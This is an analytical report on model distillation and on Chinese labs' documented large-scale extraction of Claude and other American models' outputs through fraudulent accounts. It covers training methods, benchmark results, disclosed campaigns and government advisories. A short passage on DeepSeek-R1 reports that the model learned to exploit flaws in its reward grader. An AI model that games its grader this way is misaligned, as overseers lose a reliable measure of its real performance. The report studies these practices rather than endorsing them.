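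When the leader releases a new model in month nine, both rivals fall behind again. The thief has to steal again or train a comparable base model itself, but its engineers have spent the past nine months altering someone else's model. The customer already has a working process for turning answers into training data, so it can start again immediately if it has access to the new model. If the leader shuts it out, it has only the old answers and its own research.

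The thief is probably still ahead of the customer at that point. It has had the stronger model for nine months, and it can buy answers too. But the customer can repeat its smaller gain with each release, while the thief has to break in again to steal new weights.

A rival that stole the leader's training methods instead would see no immediate benefit, but within nine months it might have trained a stronger base model of its own. The methods could still help with the next one, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods more valuable than any single model. For a country with strong engineers and too few chips, methods that save compute may well be the most useful thing to steal.

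### Where extraction begins

Developers train on web pages, which now contain a lot of text written by AI models. A Chinese model can therefore learn from ChatGPT's answers even if its developer has never opened an OpenAI account. Any ability it gains this way is extraction in the broad sense, because it came from a rival's model. It isn't unauthorised distillation, because the developer neither agreed to OpenAI's terms nor got round its access limits. However, if the developer selects those pages because they contain ChatGPT's answers, that is deliberate distillation, even if a stranger posted the text.

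Mahmood notes that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, and takes this as a sign of large-scale distillation. It may be, but a model could also pick up this habit from ordinary web pages that contain ChatGPT conversations. American developers train on those pages too, so this kind of accidental learning explains a narrowing gap only if it helped Chinese models more than American ones.

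A laboratory that distils its own model, as Google does to make Gemini Flash, is doing native research and takes nothing from a rival, provided the original model wasn't trained on a rival's answers. If a Chinese company trains a large model partly on Claude's answers and then distils it into a small one, some of the small model's ability comes from Anthropic, even though the developers sent Claude no questions to make the small model.

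## How training on another model's outputs works and how much it transfers

A model can learn a great deal from another model's answers if those answers show their reasoning and the student model is already capable enough to follow it. It learns much less about facts the answers leave out, or about how to recover from its own mistakes during a long task. Developers of leading models therefore combine distillation with RL, which makes it hard to tell how much of a model's ability came from the teacher.

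### From prompts to a trained student

The developer starts by choosing prompts, which largely determine what the student can learn. It might collect bug reports from public software projects to improve a coding agent, or competition problems with known answers to improve mathematics. It sends each prompt to the teacher, often several times, and stores the answers along with any reasoning traces it can get. It then filters the answers, using a program to run code against tests or compare a final number with the known solution. Another model can judge answers that have no simple check. The developer fine-tunes its own model on what remains and, if it has the chips and the engineers, continues with RL.

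*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek followed these steps using one of its own models as the teacher. To prepare the first training examples for R1, the company gathered thousands of reasoning problems and had an experimental model, R1-Zero, try each one several times. Programs discarded answers that were wrong, repetitive or mixed languages. Another DeepSeek model rewrote the rest to be more readable, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on these examples and ran RL. It then collected and filtered a larger set of answers, fine-tuned again and finished with more RL.

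Filtering out a teacher's failed attempts matters less than one might expect. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study from Stanford and New York University, compared students trained on all of a teacher's attempts with students trained only on the successful ones. On two kinds of task, the differences in accuracy were within the margin of error. A developer that filters also discards answers it has paid for.

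According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, most distillation uses a model to process and refine data the developer already has, which is more mundane than copying solutions. The article also warns that answers from a particular teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Even a developer with a million good answers therefore still needs research to work out how to train on them.

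### Copying probabilities and copying text

The original form of distillation copies the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Applied to a language model, the method of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trains the student to lower this loss:

−Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) log *q*ₜ(*v*)

Here *t* counts the positions in the text, and *v* ranges over the tokens in the vocabulary. Given the text up to position *t*, the teacher assigns token *v* the probability *p*ₜ(*v*), and the student assigns it *q*ₜ(*v*). The formula adds up the student's penalties, −log *q*ₜ(*v*), weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

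Suppose both models have just read "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives 90% to Canberra, 8% to Sydney and 2% to Melbourne, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. (The numbers are invented, and each name counts as one token.) The loss is 0.60, and the lowest possible is 0.38. The teacher's small probabilities are also useful, because they show that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne.

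Hinton and colleagues made the small probabilities count for more by raising a setting called the temperature, *τ*. A model first computes a raw score, *z*(*v*), for each token, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(*v*) = e^(*z*(*v*)/*τ*) / Σᵤ e^(*z*(*u*)/*τ*)

The sum over *u* covers the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The normal temperature is 1. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% become 69%, 21% and 10%.

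A customer with an API account can rarely use this method. Most frontier models do not expose their raw scores, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, so the customer has only the text the teacher wrote. The loss is then the ordinary training penalty, applied to the teacher's text:

−Σₜ log *q*ₜ(*y*ₜ)

Here *y*ₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position *t*. If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the student's penalty is −log 0.6, or 0.51, and the answer contains nothing about Sydney.

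If the customer asks the same question many times, about eight in every hundred answers will be Sydney, and the average penalty will approach the 0.60 calculated from the full probabilities. Sampled text therefore provides the same information as the full probabilities, but it is noisier and more expensive.

Larger students may gain little from a teacher's full probabilities. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), matching those probabilities raised the score of a student with 0.6 billion weights by 4.3 points on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Students with 4 billion and 8 billion weights gained nothing or lost a point, although they still had plenty of room to improve. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* tested students on simulated household chores. A student trained on short pieces of the teacher's text succeeded in 77% of unfamiliar homes, while one trained on the teacher's probabilities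 never got above 73%, even with about 15 times as much GPU time. These students are far smaller than frontier models, but the results suggest that hiding the probabilities gives a provider little protection. Hiding the reasoning trace probably protects more, since a final answer may leave out most of the steps that led to it.

### The teacher as grader

A teacher can also help without writing any training text. The student attempts a task, the teacher scores the attempt, and the developer uses the score as the reward in RL. A score contains far less information than a worked solution, but it evaluates the student's own attempt. The teacher's scores are also useful for tasks that no program can check, such as writing a clear explanation.

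Using a rival's model to grade every attempt in a large RL run would take millions of requests, spread over the whole run. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts in all, though it checked them with simple programs. Developers can avoid making so many requests by collecting a batch of judgements and using them to train their own grader. For R1, DeepSeek had its V3 model compare pairs of answers, four times per pair and in random order. It kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and used them to train a reward model, which then scored answers during RL. A follower could do the same with a rival's judgements.

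A weakness of any such grader is that the student learns to produce whatever scores well, even if the answers are no better. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that too many steps with the preference-based reward could lead the model to exploit flaws in the grader, so DeepSeek used that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final RL stage.

### Why mistakes accumulate on long tasks

An agent that repairs a program may take a hundred steps, and each one depends on those before it. The teacher's transcripts cover only the situations the teacher encountered. When the student makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it reaches a situation it has no example of, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

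In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the student has a chance *ε* of making an error at each step in situations that the teacher's examples cover. Over *T* steps, its total error grows in proportion to *εT²* in the worst case. If the student could always recover immediately, the total would be only *εT*.

Suppose *ε* is 0.1%, and that after its first error the student gets every remaining step wrong. It will get an average of 0.055 steps wrong on a 10-step task and 4.9 on a 100-step task, about 90 times as many for a task ten times as long. The longer task has more steps at which the first error can occur, and more steps after it to get wrong. If the student recovered immediately from each error, the averages would be only 0.01 and 0.1. Real agents usually do better than the worst case, since an error message or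 a failed test can reveal the problem. But they still have to choose the right next step, and the transcript of a teacher that never made the error contains no example of how to recover from it.

One remedy is to let the student start the task and have the teacher take over partway through, so that the student trains on the teacher's response to a situation the student created. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* tested this on command-line tasks, with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as the student and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 as the teacher. The researchers trained some students only on complete demonstrations, using between 1,520 and 15,209 of them, and another on a small set of demonstrations plus 760 takeovers of up to three steps each. The student trained with takeovers scored 5.4 points higher than the best of the others, and the teacher's work cost 83% less. The margin of error on the score gain is wide,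 from 0.4 to 10.4 points.

This method works through an ordinary API because the teacher only has to continue the student's unfinished work. Distillation can therefore reduce the accumulation of errors even if the provider hides its model's probabilities. Old transcripts are not enough, however, because the developer needs access to the teacher while training the student.

A developer that can see the teacher's probabilities can instead use them to score every token of the student's own attempts, a method called on-policy distillation. When *SWE-OPD* (2026) applied it to coding agents, one version of the loss improved a Qwen student but made training collapse for a student from Z.ai's GLM family.

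### Why RL needs the student's own attempts

RL goes further, because the student no longer needs a teacher's text at all. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation, has the student attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ, and the method computes

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and attempts with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose the student tries a problem 16 times, solves it 4 times and gets a reward of 1 for each success. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

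Imitation has no such contrast. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on a teacher's text amounts to setting *A* to 1 for every token, so the student gets the same credit for a crucial insight as for a pointless detour. It never learns which of its own habits lead to failure, because its own attempts aren't in the data. A rival's transcripts can't supply those attempts. Interconnects notes that most of the compute in RL goes into generating attempts, and that these must come from the model in training.

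However, RL has trouble getting started. If all 16 attempts fail, every *A* is zero and the student learns nothing. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL*, a 2026 paper on advertising agents, gives a formula that helps to show how much the starting point matters. In the ideal case, after RL,

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × e^(*R*/*β*)

where *R* is the attempt's reward and *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Take *β* = 0.1, a reward of 1 for success and a reward of 0 for failure. If the student initially succeeds once in a hundred attempts, RL could raise its success rate to 99.6%. If it succeeds once in a million, the rate would rise only to about 2%, and in practice the student would probably never produce the success it needs to learn from. A modest amount of imitation that turns one in a million into one in a hundred can therefore be worth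 far more than its direct effect on the student's scores.

*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that compared ways of training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 128 hard problems with a teacher's worked solutions. Imitating the solutions raised the model's average score by 3.0 points. Using the same solutions to guide RL, and gradually withdrawing them until the model had to solve each problem unaided, raised it by 9.0 to 10.5 points. The solutions therefore helped about three times as much when the model also practised solving the problems.

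Researchers still disagree about how well imitation generalises to new kinds of problem. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues from theory that RL strengthens every strategy that works, while imitation strengthens only the strategies in the examples. In its experiments, however, one imitation-trained model beat the RL-trained ones on a science test outside the training material. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that imitation can generalise as well as RL if there is enough data from a suitable source. The case that RL is necessary is therefore strongest for long tasks and for surpassing the teacher model.

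### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early results made distillation look rather weak. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion weights on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But in tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data didn't cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure but not its knowledge. Using a stronger base model helped much more than training on additional ChatGPT answers.

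*DeepSeek-R1* reports far better results two years later. DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on them, with no RL afterwards. The reasoning examples included R1's full working, which the ChatGPT answers of 2023 mostly lacked. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt. AIME is an American competition for strong school mathematicians, MATH-500 is a set of easier mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

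| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | Fine-tuning and RL | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | Distilled from R1 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | RL without a teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Distilled from R1 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
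| Qwen, 7 billion | Distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (for comparison) | OpenAI's own | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, a leading commercial model when OpenAI released it in May 2024. On the science questions, the student scored only 33.8%, well below GPT-4o and not far above the 25% expected from guessing. R1's examples could teach a small model to work through competition problems step by step, but not the physics and chemistry it lacked. This fits the 2023 results. Distillation transfers procedures more easily than broad knowledge, and larger students learn more from the same examples.

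The two rows for the 32-billion-weight Qwen model are the most direct evidence of how much a teacher model helps. DeepSeek trained the same base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, coding and science problems, without any of R1's examples. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version, and also did worse on the other three tests. DeepSeek concluded that distillation works extremely well for small models, and that small models trained with RL alone need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones.

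This comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which is a serious omission for a company distilling its own model but not for a follower, whose rival has already paid to develop the teacher. However, the experiment used a student much smaller than its teacher. A Chinese developer trying to match the frontier is training a large model, and large models gain more from RL alone than small ones do.

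R1-Zero is the best evidence of that. DeepSeek gave its 671-billion-weight base model problems and automatic checks on its answers, but no worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model also began to check its work and try alternative approaches. DeepSeek's earlier attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion weights had produced no meaningful improvement on AIME.

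Unlike R1-Zero, the final version of R1 was trained on worked examples, which changed its style more than its math ability. It scored 79.8% on AIME, only 1.9 points above R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval, which compares models' replies to everyday requests, its score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. R1-Zero's answers had been hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The first small set of examples seems to have reduced the model's reasoning ability. It scored 59.0% on AIME after fine-tuning on them, and the next stage of RL raised that to 74.0%.

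R1-Zero may still have benefited from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model's training data included web pages with a significant number of answers written by those models, but says it did not add such text deliberately. As a partial check, DeepSeek ran the same kind of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before OpenAI launched its first reasoning model. After RL, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The gain can't have come from OpenAI's reasoning traces, because none existed when Alibaba trained the base model, but ordinary ChatGPT answers may have helped.

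### When a stronger teacher teaches less

Better teachers don't reliably produce better students, which is some evidence against the idea that distillation explains most of a follower's progress. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that improving the teacher helps the student until the teacher gets too far ahead, after which further improvement makes the student worse.

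The study also found that a developer that would have to train a teacher just to produce one student makes better use of its compute by training the student directly. If the teacher already exists, as it does for a follower with access to a rival's model, distillation works better at first, but its advantage disappears once the student has enough data and compute of its own. However, the study used the teacher's full probabilities during pre-training, so its formulas don't carry over directly to fine-tuning on text from an API.

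*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more relevant test. The researchers, mostly at the University of Hong Kong and Huawei, turned questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into command-line tasks. They collected 8,100 successful runs from each of four teacher models on the same tasks, trained identical Qwen students on those runs and scored the students on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0.

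Of the four teacher models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the benchmark, at 69.4%, but its 32-billion-weight student scored lowest, at 15.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3%, and its student reached 20.6%. The students ranked in the same order when they had 8 billion weights. All the students did much better than the same models without this training, but remained far below their teachers.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to how explicitly the teachers worked through each task. DeepSeek's model tended to inspect files before changing them, while Claude often went straight to the solution and needed about half as many turns. A teacher that can skip these checks leaves fewer of them for a student to copy. When the researchers trained a student without the turns that inspected relevant files, its score fell from 20.6% to 17.2%. Removing the same number of random turns lowered it only to 19.1%.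 The checks help, but they account for only part of the difference. Even 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed runs produced a slightly better 32-billion-weight student than Claude's 8,100 successful runs did.

Other studies from the same year had less dramatic results. In *SWE-growth* (2026), students of the strongest teacher scored 31.1% on software tasks, almost the same as the 31.7% scored by students of a weaker one. In *ActionOPD* (2026), contrary to Yang and colleagues' finding, the stronger of two teachers produced the better students. Its students also improved by 3.3 to 6.9 points on average across four benchmarks outside their training. Its method copies the teacher's decisions but not its exact wording, which may make a terse teacher less of a problem. Together, these results suggest that a teacher's benchmark score is a poor guide to its value as a teacher. For the tasks in these experiments,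 a Chinese developer could often have done as well with a Chinese teacher as with the best American one.

What an agent learns can also be tied to its harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) found that student models trained on runs from one harness could get worse in others. Training on a mixture of three harnesses avoided this, even with the same number of examples. A company that collected transcripts from a rival's coding product would face the same problem and would benefit from generating a wider range of examples itself.

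### How much compute distillation saves

None of these experiments directly measures what a frontier developer gains from distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) has the most useful overall estimate, suggesting that distillation might let a developer reach a given level of ability with several times less compute. Its evidence is patchy by its own account, and the estimate is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

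The largest savings appear in the R1 students. To match their scores without a teacher, a developer would need several times more pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond and at least hundreds of times more on MATH-500. The results differ too much to rely on either test alone, so Epoch AI looked for examples that cover a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3, an American open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Other improvements also contributed, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation in that case. Another hint comes from OpenAI's mini models, which appear to be several times smaller than the full models. Even so, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. These savings in data and model size don't convert neatly into compute.

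The training material itself can be cheap. Epoch AI puts the amount of text needed to distil R1 at about 4 billion tokens. Generating that much would cost about $40,000 at $10 per million tokens, the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro's output. Chinese companies may have collected many times that amount from Claude alone.

Epoch adds several reasons for caution. Distillation gets harder as the student shrinks relative to the teacher, as the R1 results show. Distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, and OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts. American companies could keep their strongest models to themselves or to selected customers. Broad reasoning ability usually requires large-scale RL, so the follower still has to build the training tasks and pay for the student's attempts at them. Epoch therefore doubts that distillation could make up for a tenfold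 shortage of compute.

### How a student can surpass its teacher

A student model can become better than its teacher because developers don't make it copy every answer, mistakes included, and they keep training it afterward. If it did copy everything and then stopped learning, the teacher's ability would be roughly its limit.

The simplest way for a student model to surpass its teacher is to train only on the teacher's best outputs. R1 solves 79.8% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, but with 64 attempts at each, it solves 90.0% at least once. A developer with similar problems and a way to check the answers could therefore train a student on correct solutions to many problems that the teacher usually gets wrong. The student might then solve such problems reliably. Using several teachers with different strengths can also help, although in *SWE-growth* a student with two teachers scored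 32.0%, hardly better than the 31.7% of a student with only one of them.

RL can take the student further because it rewards attempts that work, even if they don't resemble the teacher's. R1's first training examples, for example, came from R1-Zero, and after further fine-tuning and RL it surpassed R1-Zero in most areas. R1 reached a rating of 2,029 on the competitive programming site Codeforces, compared with 1,444 for R1-Zero.

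The student may also start out as the better model. If its developer has a newer base model or better data of its own, the teacher's answers add to what the student can already do. Interconnects recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and credits much of this to good internal distillation from Opus. The article considers it unlikely that Chinese models will pass the American frontier this way, but says distillation doesn't make it impossible.

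In each case, the student surpasses its teacher because its developer adds a reliable check, its own RL or a stronger base model. Checks are easy to build for mathematics and much of programming. *DeepSeek-R1* found dependable rewards hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and a developer that uses the teacher as the judge instead has no independent way to tell when the student has done better.

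## What is documented about Chinese companies' use of American models

People at Chinese AI companies almost certainly collected American models' answers on a large scale. Anthropic has published counts of the requests it detected, American agencies have named six companies, and Chinese researchers have described their own use of American models in papers. But nobody has shown publicly how much of this material went into a leading Chinese model, or how much it improved the model.

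### What the American companies reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives separate figures for each company. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to two senators on 10 June about a larger campaign, which it blamed on operators affiliated with Alibaba. The abilities listed in the Alibaba row come from SCSP.

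| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Date | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | disclosed February 2026 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording replies on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | disclosed February 2026 | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | disclosed February 2026 | Agentic coding, tool use |
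| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the February total, while DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three companies, accounted for less than 1%. The Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so these accounts broke its rules no matter why their users wanted the answers.

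According to Anthropic, the companies wanted Claude to produce tens of thousands of distinct tasks for RL, as well as answers to copy. A developer can take RL tasks from somebody else, but its own model still has to attempt them. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind finished ones. Reasoning written afterwards may differ from Claude's original trace, but a student model could still learn from it. DeepSeek also had Claude write replies to politically sensitive questions that would be safe under Chinese censorship, a use unrelated to closing the AI gap.

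Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, which rest on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax case is the most informative because Anthropic found the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That shift is hard to explain as ordinary use, and the timing of the campaign also matched MiniMax's published product plans.

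Even so, Anthropic could not see which answers MiniMax kept or how much they improved the model. Anthropic is also an interested party, since it competes with these companies and used the February announcement to argue for export controls on chips. SCSP points out that nobody has independently verified the counts, and treats them as lower bounds that cover different periods. The order of the companies in the table may therefore partly reflect when Anthropic was looking.

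The other American companies have disclosed less. On 12 February OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, fewer than Anthropic attributed even to DeepSeek. The only large counts come from Anthropic, and they can't show how much the same developers took from GPT or Gemini.

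By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies, including Zhipu and the phone maker Xiaomi. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a digest of an article in The Hacker News, reports 151 million exchanges in one operation that Anthropic linked to Alibaba. The operation targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and its total may include the exchanges in the June letter. Across the campaigns, developers also fed conversations between their own models and users to Claude. This resembles the takeover method in the command-line experiments, in which the teacher responds to situations the student created. Some developers bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, and Anthropic's counts of fraudulent traffic could easily omit those conversations.

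### How much text the exchanges contain

A count of exchanges means little without some idea of their length. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, which is plausible for coding agents that read long files. Moonshot and MiniMax together had 16.4 million exchanges:

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

The fine-tuning data for the open model Olmo 3 came to 20 billion tokens. The two companies' collections would be 8 to 20 times that size. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and writes Interconnects, thinks a developer could reasonably use ten times Olmo 3's amount, or 200 billion tokens. MiniMax's share alone, at 130 to 325 billion tokens, could therefore have filled a very large fine-tuning set.

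Pre-training uses far more text. DeepSeek trained the base model of V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, and 164 to 410 billion tokens is only 1.1% to 2.8% of that. If the exchanges made a large difference, it was probably in the later stages of training, when a comparatively small amount of well-chosen text can greatly change a model's behaviour.

The assumed length of each exchange is the weak point in this arithmetic. In September, the American agencies described "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests closer to a thousand tokens per exchange. At that length, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 16.4 billion tokens, slightly less than the Olmo 3 set. The agencies may have meant the phrase loosely. An agent's requests also tend to repeat the earlier conversation, so even a correct total would count much of the same text several times.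 And a developer that filtered the answers would have trained on only some of them.

At the same assumed length per exchange, the 28.8 million Alibaba exchanges would total 288 to 720 billion tokens, and the 151 million would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. The last range is 10% to 26% of V3's pre-training text, far more than anyone would normally use for fine-tuning. Either the exchanges were much shorter or a good part of the traffic had some other purpose. ClawBeat's digest mentions one possibility, that some developers quietly passed their own customers' requests on to Claude.

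Even a small number of exchanges can matter if they are used for grading, which needs less data than imitation. Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, and they are few as examples to imitate, since DeepSeek used 800,000 to train the small models it distilled from R1. But DeepSeek built R1's preference-based grader from 66,000 pairs of answers, each compared four times, or 264,000 judgements. If half of the 150,000 exchanges were grading requests, they would have supplied more than a quarter as many judgements. Anthropic has not published what share were grading requests.

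### The agencies' advisory

The fullest official account is the advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026. The agencies allege that six named companies have collected output from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web notes that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed the collection.

The advisory adds something that Anthropic's counts lack, because it links particular American models to particular Chinese ones:

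- Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and "significant" Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3.
- MiniMax used output from Claude and Gemini to improve its M2 model in late 2025. It also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its own software development.
- StepFun used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agent abilities of Step 4, between late 2025 and early 2026.
- Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025, for purposes that included software engineering and customer-service dialogue.
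- Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026.

The agencies haven't published the data behind these findings. They may have intelligence they can't release. They may also be relying partly on the American companies, since Anthropic was already sharing technical indicators with the authorities in February. The advisory therefore can't count as fully independent confirmation of what Anthropic reported.

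The dates in the section on DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the twelve models include GPT-5, released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025, but DeepSeek still could not have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of the year.

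The list of twelve models does not include o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI launched in September 2024. OpenAI's original complaint about R1, as Interconnects recalls it, was that DeepSeek had taken the hidden reasoning traces of OpenAI's models, and o1 was the obvious source. The list does include GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which both existed in time for the original R1. However, GPT-4o was far worse than R1 at competition mathematics, so R1 can hardly have learned that skill from it. GPT-4o could have helped with writing and general answers, which are among the abilities the agencies mention. The public list may be incomplete, but as it stands it does little to explain R1, the model that started the dispute.

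The claim about Kimi K3 is more plausible, although the dates leave little time. Claude Fable 5 became public on 9 June. Freifeld reports that Anthropic disabled access to it worldwide after the Commerce Department imposed restrictions on 12 June. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it had about five weeks at most to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. MiniMax's switch within a day shows that a prepared team can collect answers quickly. But Fable 5's answers could have affected only the last stages of Kimi K3's training, after Moonshot had built the base model.

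OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b doesn't belong with the other entries on the Moonshot list. It is an open-weight model released under a permissive licence, so Moonshot needed neither an account nor OpenAI's permission to train on its output.

### What Chinese researchers have published

Chinese papers are better evidence of how the answers were used, because they describe the training. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents for the investigation that AsiaOne published in November 2026. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

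The most important of these papers comes from Alibaba. In April 2025, its researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the results and trained smaller Qwen models on them. This account comes from a leading company's own staff, so it doesn't depend on claims by Anthropic or the US government. But it concerns small models and language coverage, and provides little evidence about how Alibaba trained its strongest models to reason or write software.

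In a similar paper from February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. Reuters also found companies developing software to automate distillation, and specialist workers preparing the material. Its review therefore shows that distillation has become routine in Chinese industry, often to make models cheaper to run. In official documents, including a policy package for manufacturing that eight agencies published in January, the government also encourages distillation but doesn't tell companies to use American models.

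Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of papers from 2024 to 2026 for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. In one, a team at Xidian University collected eight responses to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT, corrected the weaker ones by hand and reported that the student model improved greatly. Another team, from a military unit, distilled GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarised code about as well as GPT-3.5 did. Cheung notes that Chinese journals take a year or two to publish, so most of these experiments used American models from 2023 and 2024. Companies also have good reasons not to disclose distillation, so the literature probably understates how common it was, though by an unknown amount.

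Some of Cheung's evidence is weaker than it looks. He cites one paper as an attempt to hide distillation from the teacher model's owner, but its title describes a different problem, a backdoor attack in federated learning (tampering with a model that several parties train together). Three other footnotes seem to have been switched with one another. Cheung calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models in his summary but "not decisive" in his conclusion, and the papers fit the second description better.

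### Models that give the wrong name

Researchers can also look for signs that a model was trained on another model's outputs. A team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote prompts to get Chinese models to name their maker. Alibaba's Qwen-Max produced a response identifying itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 produced one naming OpenAI as its creator. According to Cheung, the team ranked these two and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus at or near the top for suspected distillation.

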